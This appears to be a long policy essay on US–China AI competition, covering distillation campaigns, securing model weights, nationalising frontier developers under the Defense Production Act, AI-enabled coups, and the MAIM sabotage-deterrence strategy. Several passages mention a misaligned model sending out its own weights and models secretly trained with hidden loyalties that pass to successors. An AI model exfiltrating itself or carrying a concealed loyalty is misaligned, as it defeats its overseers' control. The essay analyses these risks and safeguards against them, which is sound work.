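A rival can also learn from a model without breaking in. In distillation, a developer trains a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. Companies distill their own models to make cheaper versions. Distilling a competitor's model can break the terms of service, but distillation itself is legal and common, as Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite* (2026) notes.

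Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026) accused three Chinese developers of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. According to Just Security, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had also got around OpenAI's access limits.

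In September, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, made the same accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) and added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu) to the list of accused companies. They described distillation as the core of the six companies' development strategy and thought the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

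The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied by mid-2025, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August of that year. They also report that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable had been on the market for only about 19 days when Moonshot announced K3, so copying it could have improved the last stage of K3's training but can hardly explain the whole model.

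China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless on September 9. It described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acted against Chinese developers (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reported that by mid-October Washington had not put any Chinese developer on its trade blacklist over distillation. The agencies advised American companies to detect suspicious use, share what they learn, and subtly alter the answers that suspected copiers receive.

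Chinese documents are better evidence for the general charge than American accusations are. Reuters reviewed more than 300 papers, patents, job notices and other records and found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output. In an earlier review of more than 80 papers and patents, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), Reuters found military researchers doing the same.

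Companies that copy other companies' models also need chips. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the usual gap between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all access to overseas computing. Distillation works only on models that outsiders can question, so a company can prevent it completely by never releasing a model, but this also keeps the model away from independent testers.

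### What government help would cost

The easiest way for the government to help is to share information. Intelligence agencies know which foreign groups are attacking whom, but much of that knowledge is classified, so they can share it only with people who hold a security clearance, which the government grants after a background investigation. If a few of a company's security staff had clearances, agencies could warn them in detail, and the company could otherwise work as before.

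Requiring security clearances for everyone who works on frontier models would change whom an AI company can employ. Investigations often take months, and clearances normally go only to US citizens, while much of the industry's talent comes from abroad. Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues (2026) note in *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies* that five of the six technology leaders to whom Trump gave national medals in October were immigrants. In April, a senior member of OpenAI's national security team had called foreign hires a "national strategic asset" and asked for a faster path to citizenship for them.

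Vetting would also miss some spies. The engineer the FBI arrested had studied at MIT, worked at Meta and lived in the United States for more than a decade. Even American intelligence agencies, which vet all their staff, have suffered severe breaches.

Isolated data centers would protect the weights better but would slow companies down. At SL5, a company keeps its weights on a network with no outside connection, except for the copies that serve customers, and supervises everyone who enters the data center. Some of RAND's experts thought access had to be limited to a few dozen people at most, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. A partial solution is to let many researchers use a model through software that prevents them from copying it.

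If the strictest security measures slowed a company's research by 20 percent, it would lose a one-month lead over an American rival in five months, but a six-month lead over a Chinese rival would last two and a half years. Domestic competition is therefore a stronger reason to delay these measures than competition with China. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* argues that even a safety-minded company should not adopt SL5 alone, partly because less careful rivals would then pressure it to hurry. A government could remove most of that disadvantage by requiring the same measures of every leading developer.

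### Secrecy and safety

Limiting who knows about a model protects it from spies but also leaves fewer people to notice that something is wrong. Suppose each person who knows has a 2 percent chance of spotting a hidden problem and reporting it outside the project, and a 0.5 percent chance of passing secrets to a foreign power. If n people know and act independently, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, and the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.995ⁿ. The last row of the table adds five inspectors whose job is to find and report the problem, each with a 30 percent chance of doing so.

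| Who knows | Somebody reports the problem | Somebody leaks |
|---|---|---|
| 200 staff | 98% | 63% |
| 20 staff | 33% | 10% |
| 20 staff and 5 inspectors | 89% | 12% |

The probabilities are invented, and colleagues who share a boss do not act independently. But a few people with real access and a duty to inspect can replace most of the oversight that secrecy removes, while adding little risk of a leak.

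Without such a rule, a company would probably cut the wrong people. In *AI 2027*, 200 employees know about Agent-2, of whom 140 work on making models more capable and only ten work on alignment. A manager who kept only the people needed to finish the next model would keep those working on capabilities. Classification makes this worse, since an employee who takes classified evidence to a journalist can go to prison.

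Securing the weights themselves conflicts much less with oversight. A company can restrict access to them and still tell inspectors that the model exists, how staff use it and how it did in tests. Limits on copying also make it harder for a misaligned model to send its own weights elsewhere. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends starting with riskier internal models, some of which have no safeguards or were trained to misbehave for research. These models need inspection as well as security because outsiders know least about them.

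### Would better security slow the race?

One argument is that a company can be careful only if its lead is secure. In the Armstrong model, the level of safety a leader can maintain depends on the size of its lead, so a theft that closes the gap reduces that level to zero. If a rival can steal a model, pausing to test it gives the rival time to catch up.

The opposite argument is that theft makes winning less valuable, so security encourages racing. Take the case in the earlier two-country game where both countries raced. A country racing alone gained 10 points by winning and lost 5 on average to the risk of catastrophe. Now suppose that the loser has a probability t of stealing the winner's model, which cancels the gain and the loss. Racing alone then pays

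10(1 − t) − 5,

which is positive only if t is below one half. The same threshold applies against a rival that is racing. If theft is more likely than not, both countries do better by holding back, and perfect security would start the race again. This assumes that a hasty thief adds no danger of its own, which is doubtful.

The second argument is about whether to enter a race, but American companies entered this one long ago. Chinese developers have been copying their models since at least late 2024, and investors have kept paying for new ones. So better security is unlikely to make American companies race much harder. It would make caution possible for them, but a company with an American competitor one month behind would still feel little freedom to slow down.

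The effect on China is harder to predict. Most of its known frontier models have open weights, so for now it has more to gain from spying than to lose from being spied on. If theft stopped working, Beijing might settle for a slower pace, spend much more on its own research, or try to hold the Americans back.

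## Should a government take over or merge the leading AI projects?

A company will find it hard to accept strict security while an American rival is a month behind. A government could end this competition by merging the leading developers into a centralized project, a single national effort that it runs or directs. Full public ownership would be the strongest form of control, but there are many weaker ones.

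Politicians on both the American right and left have shown interest in public stakes in AI companies. In June 2026 President Trump said the government might take stakes in leading AI companies and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). One proposal would have OpenAI donate shares to a "Public Wealth Fund", and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, reports that Trump spoke of "a partnership in this revolution".

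### From contracts to ownership

| Step | What the government gains | Possible legal basis | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | A say in how it uses a model | Procurement law | The company can refuse |
| Shares or board seats | Votes, vetoes or profits | A deal with the owners | Owners must agree; Congress controls the money |
| Priority orders | First place in the queue | DPA, Title I | Mostly covers existing products |
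| Directed compute | Control over who uses the chips | DPA, Title I | Barely tested in court |
| Secrecy | Control over what staff reveal | Clearances, secrecy orders | Free speech; gaps in the law |
| Temporary seizure | Control of the company | Emergency powers | A 1952 Supreme Court ruling |
| Public ownership | Everything | A new act of Congress | Owners must receive fair payment |

A small stake can give a government a lot of control if it comes with the right terms. In 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel and a "golden share" in US Steel that lets it veto certain decisions. A golden share in an AI company could include a veto over training a larger model. Ordinary shares would give the government a conflict of interest. If it owned 10 percent of a company worth $1 trillion, and blocking a release as a precaution cut the share price by 5 percent,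 its stake would lose $5 billion in value.

Buying control on the stock market would cost far more than existing programs could pay. The Pentagon's entire DPA budget request for 2027 was about $30.4 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). That amount would buy 3 percent of the same company.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

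Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. Presidents have since used it for purposes from missile production to deliveries of baby formula, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*. Under Title I, the government regularly puts its own orders ahead of other customers'. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, separates this routine power from the contested powers to require a company to accept a contract and to "allocate materials, services, and facilities" for national defense. The government used the allocation power to ration aluminum and copper in the 1950s but has barely used it since.

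The government's power to allocate chips could produce a merger. If officials directed most advanced chips to one project, other companies could no longer train frontier models, even though their ownership hadn't changed. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that this could resemble nationalization in practice, but that lawyers dispute whether it would work without approval from Congress or the courts. Officials would first need to know where the chips are. Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, suggests building a register of them using section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the government gather information.

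The president must find that a material is scarce and essential to defense, and that the government cannot otherwise get it without seriously disrupting the civilian market. AI chips could plausibly meet that test. The major questions doctrine is a harder obstacle. Under it, courts expect clear authorization from Congress before they accept a claim to vast power. Rozenshtein points out that the Supreme Court recently used the doctrine to strike down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs. A law that mentions allocating facilities may not be clear enough to support reorganizing a whole industry.

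Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reports that during the Pentagon's February 2026 dispute with Anthropic, officials said they could invoke the DPA to use the company's software without its agreement. The dispute did not test whether the law allows this. Rozenshtein considers two versions of the demand. If the government made Anthropic drop the limits in its contract, the model would not change, so the government could argue that it was ordering the same product on different terms. Forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude would look more like ordering a new product, which companies may refuse to supply unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. It would also raise an unsettled free-speech question, since training involves choices about what a model will express.

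Because refusing such an order can be a crime, a company would probably obey under protest and ask a judge to suspend the order within days. But a credible threat alone may be enough to change its behavior. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that helping officials "extort American companies" was not why Congress passed the DPA.

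Most of the Act's powers also expire unless Congress renews them. They lapsed for several weeks in late 2025, and in a lapse agencies cannot issue new priority contracts, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. Congress then extended them to September 30, 2026. The following month the administration announced that it would use DPA money to increase fuel production, as CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* (2026) reports, so at least some of the powers apparently remained available. A House bill, which a committee approved 41–0 in April, would restrict Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. However, presidents can declare national emergencies fairly freely, which would weaken the restriction.

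### Seizure, secrecy and new laws

In 1952, when a strike threatened steel production during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the government to run the mills. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Truman could not seize the mills without authority from Congress. The Defense Production Act (DPA) at the time included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense.

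A 1948 draft law still lets the president take over a plant that refuses certain military orders, but it covers articles and materials for the armed forces, so it fits a general-purpose AI developer poorly. The main emergency economic law concerns foreign threats and foreign interests in property. The president could use it to cut off a foreign investor, but it gives the president no general power to run an American company.

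Secrecy powers have similar gaps. A 1951 law lets the government order an inventor to keep a patent application secret, but an AI company can avoid such an order by not applying for a patent. Officials can classify only information that the government owns or controls, so they normally can't classify a company's own discoveries without a contract or some other arrangement with the government. In 1979 a judge relied partly on a law about nuclear secrets to temporarily stop a magazine from publishing an article about hydrogen bomb design, but Congress has passed no equivalent law for AI.

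New legislation would be by far the safest legal route. Congress could create a project, define its powers and buy out the companies, but the Constitution requires the government to pay a fair price for property it takes. Buying developers worth more than a trillion dollars each could cost more than the annual defense budget.

### How the Manhattan Project differed

In 2024 the USCC, a congressional commission, proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI without specifying its size. The name hardly fits the plan, because no investor would have paid for an atomic bomb in 1942, whereas AI companies already have the money. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or more than $30 billion in today's money. On the Stanford figures, one year of American private investment in AI would pay for eight or nine such projects. A federal program would therefore mostly buy influence over work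 that is happening anyway.

Private companies also worked on the atomic bomb. DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, but the government owned the plant and the plutonium. Under the commission's proposal, companies would receive multiyear contracts, keep their businesses, and could still sell models to other customers, so the commercial race would continue.

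At its peak the Manhattan Project employed around 125,000 people, most of whom did not know what they were making. Truman learned the details only after becoming president. Despite this secrecy, the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union the bomb's design. An AI program that starts with a public report to Congress and depends on companies with millions of customers could never be that secret, and Beijing would know about it from the first day.

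The Manhattan Project shows a risk of racing a rival. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that several of its scientists later thought mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress had made the project less cautious. When it became clear in late 1944 that Germany had no bomb program worth racing, the physicist Joseph Rotblat left, but nearly everyone else stayed.

### The case for one project

A merged project would have more room to be careful. Suppose three companies have equal amounts of compute and each trains its own frontier model. Together they could train one such model with a third of their chips, as fast as each did before, and use the rest for testing, safety research and customers. Their nearest rival would be in China, four to eight months behind on public models, rather than another US company. If a lead does improve safety, merging is the safest way to get one, because nobody has to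 develop AI any faster.

One set of rules would also be easier to keep. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause partly because competitors might not pause too. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that a government project could set a single threshold for stopping without giving an advantage to the least careful company. Intelligence agencies could focus on protecting one organization, and its leaders could accept security measures that slow its work without losing customers to a domestic rival.

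There is also a democratic argument for a government takeover. Company executives now decide whether to train and use systems that their own employees fear the companies cannot control, and voters cannot remove those executives as they can a president or members of Congress. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that it cannot be left "in the hands of oligarchs".

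Marsh supports the idea with qualifications. He thinks if private companies race without oversight, at least one will very probably rush into misaligned superintelligence. He prefers a plan in which the government helps build an American lead of at least a year and uses that time for alignment research done by AI. But he thinks an international agreement would be much safer still, with about half the risk of a takeover by AI or by a small group of people. The present lead is less than a year, so the plan might begin with more racing.

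### The case against it

A US national project could make China race harder. Beijing has not merged its own AI companies, but an American merger, especially one with military sponsors, would give Chinese leaders a strong reason to reconsider. Marsh warns that China might conclude that the United States was seeking a decisive advantage and respond with escalating threats that could end in war.

Merging companies also removes outside checks on their work. Amazon's researchers found the flaw in Fable's safeguards, and rival developers often test similar systems with different methods. A safety researcher who loses an argument at one company can move to another. In a single project, one mistaken belief about alignment could affect every frontier model in the country, and a researcher who left would have nowhere to continue the work.

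Merging the projects might slow research for bad reasons as well as good ones. Marsh lists low government pay, heavy management and demands for political loyalty as obstacles to hiring. The companies also use different software and chips, which would take time to combine. People who want slower progress may welcome the delay, but the reorganization could disrupt security and safety teams just as the models became dangerous. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) objects to the whole approach and observes that technological revolutions regularly produce calls for central control in the name of safety or sharing wealth.

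Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a less nationalistic approach in which the United States and its allies form a public-private partnership. It would begin with a pilot project, grow if the pilot succeeded, absorb the remaining frontier projects and then seek agreements with adversaries. Access to scarce chips would give countries and companies a reason to join. Allied governments could object if Washington misused the project, a check that a purely American project would lack. But Belfield expects such institutions to take years or decades to build. The plan also depends on frontier training remaining enormously expensive, because developers could work outside the partnership if better algorithms let small groups train frontier models.

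### Seven safety features

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse asks how to make such a project less dangerous if the government creates one, but takes no position on whether it should. The paper announces four priorities but lists only three: continuing to measure how difficult alignment is, keeping the option of stopping, and planning from the start for the world after AGI. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven features to support them.

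1. Information escalation: Technical teams report at regular intervals, whenever they increase training compute by a set amount, and whenever a model shows an ability on a fixed list. Urgent warnings go through a channel like CRITIC, which in its first year cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one. Staff can also take a disagreement to a panel outside their chain of command, with a representative who keeps them anonymous.
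2. Pause protocols: Any technical employee can stop a training run through a designated colleague, who avoids contact with the model so that it cannot manipulate them. Longer pauses need approval from more senior people. Before major steps, such as internal deployment, the team must present a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the step is safe.
3. Board oversight: Civilian technical experts decide whether a large training run or internal use can go ahead. Congress gives their decisions legal force, and the most consequential ones need a supermajority.
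4. Audit and risk monitoring: One team checks whether the safety measures work. Another estimates the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint and has no part in managing the project.
5. A geopolitics division: Analysts outside the development teams track foreign progress, so that nobody exaggerates a rival's position to justify going faster. They also prepare for crises such as stolen weights, threats of war or a coup within the project.
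6. A verification project: A national laboratory develops ways to check compliance with a future international agreement, with less secrecy than the main project and help from other countries.
7. An automated research plan: The board limits what AI researchers may do and how much they may speed up the work. If AI made research 30 times faster, humans might need 30 times as many hours to review it.

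Letting employees stop a training run need not be disruptive if the halts are short. If 1,000 employees each raised one false alarm every ten years, the project would have 100 unnecessary halts a year. If each lasted an hour, they would take up about 1 percent of its training time. If each lasted a week, the project would hardly run at all, so longer pauses need senior approval.

The proposed AGI board is the most important departure from the Manhattan Project. In 1945 a civilian body called the Interim Committee advised on nuclear policy, with four physicists as its scientific advisers. Other scientists petitioned against using the bomb on Japan, but their petitions were not binding. Hastings-Woodhouse bases the AGI board's membership rules partly on those of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has five members, all subject to Senate approval and no more than three from one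 party. The safety board can only recommend changes, whereas the AGI board could forbid a step.

The greatest weakness is that nobody can yet write a convincing safety case for a system much more capable than today's. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that following the rules would therefore delay AGI. A government that created the project to beat China would face strong pressure to abandon those rules. The board also judges only technical safety, so it could approve a perfectly obedient model without considering whom the model obeys.

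### When leaders no longer need people

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar address that problem in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Even dictators need soldiers to use force, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy going, and these people can refuse. In August 1991, when hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. If AI that always obeys can do the work of soldiers, officials and other workers, a leader no longer needs their consent.

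Suppose an illegal plan needs 100 people, each with a 5 percent chance of refusing in a way that stops it. The chance that all of them go along is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent. If obedient AI replaces 90 of them, the chance rises to 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. Real people influence one another, and a plot might survive some refusals, but replacing people with obedient AI still makes the plan more likely to succeed.

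The paper describes three dangers. A head of government or company could deploy AI that is openly loyal to that person instead of to the law. Someone could secretly train a loyalty into a model, and models that do AI research could then pass that loyalty on to their successors. A small group could also have exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking and weapons design, leaving the people who should restrain the group outmatched.

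These dangers remain even if alignment succeeds. An AI that reliably does what its developers intend poses less risk of misalignment, but it is also more useful to a developer who intends a coup. Centralization makes exclusive access more likely because it leaves no comparable model outside the project.

Private companies can concentrate power too. Marsh thinks much of the danger comes from company leaders acting in secret, and considers the United States fairly resistant to coups. A government project with inspectors might be safer than a company whose chief executive alone controls the best model. But a president already commands the armed forces and the federal police, so giving a president control of the country's only frontier AI is more dangerous than giving it to an executive who commands neither.

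### Safeguards against a takeover

The most direct safeguard is to publish rules for model behavior, which could require the AI to refuse to help anyone, including the president and the project's leaders, seize power illegally. The rules would have to cover internal and classified models, since people attempting a coup would be unlikely to use the public version. Outsiders would also need to test whether each model followed the rules and look for hidden loyalties, though current tests might miss a loyalty that a skilled developer had concealed.

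Dividing authority over an AI model makes it harder to change the model's rules quietly. One group could write the rules, another could train the model and a third could inspect it, with no one in any group able to override the other two. The military could also buy from more than one supplier, so that a hidden loyalty in one supplier's models would not spread through all military systems. Merging all the leading developers would remove that protection.

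Congress and the courts need access before a crisis. Marsh proposes a joint congressional committee on AGI, which could initially run for two years, with specialist staff and the power to hold hearings, handle classified information and issue subpoenas. Judges would need a way to hear secret disputes in which someone argues against the government. Congress and the courts might also need their own access to capable AI, because a few lawyers could not review the work of hundreds of thousands of AI researchers unaided.

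Whistleblowers need protection when they report uncertain dangers. Federal law protects contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but an employee who suspects that a model has a hidden loyalty may be unable to prove a danger that specific. Hastings-Woodhouse discusses a standard of "reasonable belief" that reporting would reduce the chance of catastrophe. The project would also need inspectors with security clearances who could receive classified evidence, so that employees could report concerns without risking prison.

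The joint company-government committee in *AI 2027* falls well short of these safeguards. Its members run the project they are supposed to judge, and even in the hopeful ending they divide authority only among themselves. The public cannot tell whom the AI serves, Congress has no access until after a leak, and the company has already pushed out likely whistleblowers.

If Hastings-Woodhouse's supermajority meant two-thirds, the story's 6–4 vote to keep using Agent-4 would have failed, and the developers would have had to show that the model was safe. But a supermajority rule could not have stopped ten people who all wanted to keep power for themselves.

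### When centralization would reduce risk

Suppose three companies each have a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophic accident, and there is a 1 percent chance that somebody uses AI to seize power. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one of these events is 1 − 0.95³ × 0.99, or about 15 percent. A merged project removes two of the possible accidents but may make a seizure of power more likely. The table shows how high the risk of a seizure can rise before the merger increases the total risk.

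| Assumption about accidents | Highest acceptable risk of a seizure |
|---|---|
| Independent company risks; merged project at 5% | 11% |
| Independent company risks; merged project at 10% | 6% |
| Overlapping company risks of 7% in total; merged project at 5% | 3% |
| Overlapping company risks of 7% in total; merged project at 10% | None |

The numbers are invented, but they show what the argument depends on. If the companies use similar methods and would fail in similar ways, merging them prevents fewer accidents. If the merged project uses its extra chips to go faster, it may cause more danger than it prevents, and the merger would then be a mistake even if everyone in charge is honest.

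Centralization would therefore reduce risk only if the project included every American developer near the frontier, used its larger lead to proceed more cautiously, and did not provoke China into a more dangerous response. The safeguards would also have to be working before the merger, because people who already control the only frontier AI have little reason to accept new limits and may be hard to compel.

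The United States does not meet these conditions. Congress has set no standards for such a project, and the Pentagon's threat to use the DPA was meant to remove a company's limits on military use. A serious accident could persuade Congress to write the safeguards into law, but if officials assembled a project in the weeks after the accident, it would probably begin without them.

Some of the benefits do not require a merger. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets competitors make voluntary agreements under government supervision, with some protection from antitrust law, and unlike most of the Act it has no expiry date. The leading developers could use it to adopt the same security rules and the same thresholds for pausing. A voluntary agreement might break down under pressure, so Congress would eventually have to make the important parts binding. But there would still be several independent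 companies, so a president who wanted AI loyal to one person would have to win over more than one of them.

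## Could the threat of sabotage hold a rival back?

A government that fears a rival's AI project could threaten to sabotage it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) builds a national strategy around that threat. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit; Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang was then running Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If a state makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds, and the expectation of sabotage should deter states from making such a bid.

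### The steps from spying to missiles

A rival's superintelligence could threaten a government's survival whether the rival lost control of it or used it to dominate other states, so Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the government to wait and see. They expect it to start with mild measures and move up:

1. Espionage: Spies find out how far the project has got.
2. Covert sabotage: Hackers or insiders quietly spoil training runs.
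3. Open cyberattacks: Hackers disable the project without hiding that somebody attacked it.
4. Physical attacks: Missiles or other weapons destroy data centers.
5. Wider hostilities: The attacker threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Each step gives the rival a chance to back down before the next.

The strategy proposes deterrence by sabotage, but it also holds that the threat already exists, whether or not any government announces it. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) explains that frontier data centers cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that builders cannot easily put them underground. It adds that most developers have weak security, that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years, and that intelligence agencies already spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks routinely.

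Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to preserve this vulnerability and make it less dangerous. Governments would tell one another which projects they would attack. They would build data centers far from cities, so that a strike would kill few people, and leave the buildings unhardened. They would also accept inspections to prevent the bombing of data centers that only run chatbots.

### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

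The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which each superpower could destroy the other even after a surprise attack.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the response | A nuclear attack | A bid for AI dominance |
| What the other side stands to lose | Its cities | Its AI project, and more if the conflict grows |
| How visible the trigger is | Satellites and radar detect missile launches | Spies have to infer it |
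| Deadline for responding | None, if the weapons survive | Before the rival's AI can protect the project |
| Recovery | Practically impossible | Possible, by rebuilding and retraining |

The deadline for acting matters most. A nuclear-armed submarine can fire back days after an attack, so neither side gains by striking first, and a government that gets an alarming report has time to check it. Under MAIM, a government that waits too long loses its chance to sabotage its rival's project. Mazarr concludes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on the futility of striking first.

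Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence and call the nuclear parallel a teaching aid. MAIM works by preemption, so it does not need a force that survives an attack. It also does not need the victim to know who did the damage, since a developer that expects sabotage has a reason to hold back no matter who is behind it. This is a fair answer to critics who only list the differences between the two systems.

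Their own comparison, with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program, gives their argument less support. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) judged in November that American and Israeli attempts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities and make Tehran negotiate the program away had so far not succeeded. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, while the United States and China both have them.

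### Could a government recognize a bid for dominance?

Hendrycks proposes drawing a red line at thousands of AIs doing AI research with no human involvement. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, object that a developer can approach such a line in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Events since then support their objection. The share of longer research tasks that OpenAI's agents finished unaided doubled between March and October 2026, but no month stands out as the one when a rival should have acted.

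Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a vague line can still deter. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. But everyone would notice if the grid went down, which makes that vague line much easier to enforce than one around a gradual process inside a company.

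Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that this process is hard to see. Spies can count chips and photograph data centers, but better algorithms leave few outward signs. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised.

Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a rival has begun a bid for dominance. An agency would detect a real bid 90 percent of the time, but would also raise the alarm 10 percent of the time when there was none. The chance that an alarm is correct is

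0.05 × 0.9 ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 32 percent.

About two alarms in three would be false, and a government acting on them would mostly attack projects that posed no immediate threat. A similar false alarm may already have happened at sea. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care* (Biddle, 2026) recounts a CNN report that an American military analyst used a language model to write an intelligence report, which wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. American forces quickly prepared to intercept the ship.

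Inspections would reduce such errors, and Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the threat of sabotage to persuade rivals to allow them. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) calls this circular, because a government would have to threaten an attack over a line it could not monitor until the threat had persuaded its rival to accept inspections. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at advanced chip factories or large concentrations of compute, which outsiders can see. This is the best of the proposed fixes, but the leading companies already operate data centers that large, so a government would have to threaten force over something most of the world considers normal business. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to adapt, as they did to nuclear deterrence, although those norms changed after atomic bombs had destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

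The critics also disagree with Hendrycks and Khoja about speed. MIRI cites fears that automated research could reach superintelligence before anyone could respond, while Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections allow months or years. The median forecast in *AI 2027*, just over a year, supports Hendrycks and Khoja, but the forecast range started at three months.

### Would sabotage stop the project?

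Developers save copies of a model during training, so they can go back to the last good copy after an attack. Hardware sabotage is also less thorough than its reputation suggests. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached, according to MIRI. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues argued that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

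However, an attacker doesn't need to destroy every data center to slow a project down. If a project has 20 equal data centers and each attack has an independent 90 percent chance of success, the chance of destroying all of them is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. But on average only two would survive, leaving the project with a tenth of its compute. Progress would slow sharply, even though the developer would still have its model and its ideas.

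A country four to eight months behind could catch up if sabotage delayed the leader by that long. The delay would not end the race, though, and the follower might prefer theft, which closes the gap without destroying anything. A commenter defending MAIM under Wildeford and Delaney's article says stealing model weights is arguably a form of sabotage, because it reduces the leader's advantage. Theft will remain an easier option for Beijing than attacking American companies until those companies secure their models against Chinese spies.

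The threat also has to change the leader's mind. Let C be the cost of a project, V the value of succeeding, and s the chance that sabotage stops it. A state that cares only about the average result should go ahead if

(1 − s)V > C.

Even if sabotage works 90 percent of the time, a superintelligence project is worth attempting when success is worth more than ten times the cost. A government that believes superintelligence would secure lasting dominance would value it far more than that. Leaders who hate large losses might still stop, but RAND's critics point out that stopping voluntarily also means giving up the program, so a state loses little more by trying.

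Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without stopping every project. A determined rival would have to spend time and money on protection, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. Threats aimed at fully automated research could also push it towards safer methods. The point about protection is convincing, because dispersing or hardening data centers is expensive. The point about intentions is weaker, since a company that hardens its systems against thieves looks much like one preparing a bid for dominance.

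Better security around AI projects could leave rivals with only more dangerous ways to stop them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) favors deterrence over racing but warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, only missile strikes would still work. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says stability depends on each side being able to see and sabotage the other's project, so neither has a reason to welcome the other's defenses.

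### Would an attack start a war?

Under the Pentagon's 2018 nuclear policy, the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, as Wildeford and Delaney note. Hendrycks and Khoja use the same kind of threat to argue that vague red lines work. If the threat does work, it should also deter China from crippling American data centers.

Whether an attack is worth the risk depends heavily on what a government is trying to prevent. If an attack would stop a real bid for domination half the time, and the bid would otherwise succeed, then acting on the alarm that has a 32 percent chance of being correct would prevent domination in 16 percent of cases. If domination were as bad as nuclear war, the attack would make sense only if it had less than a 16 percent chance of starting a nuclear war. If domination were a tenth as bad, the limit would be 1.6 percent.

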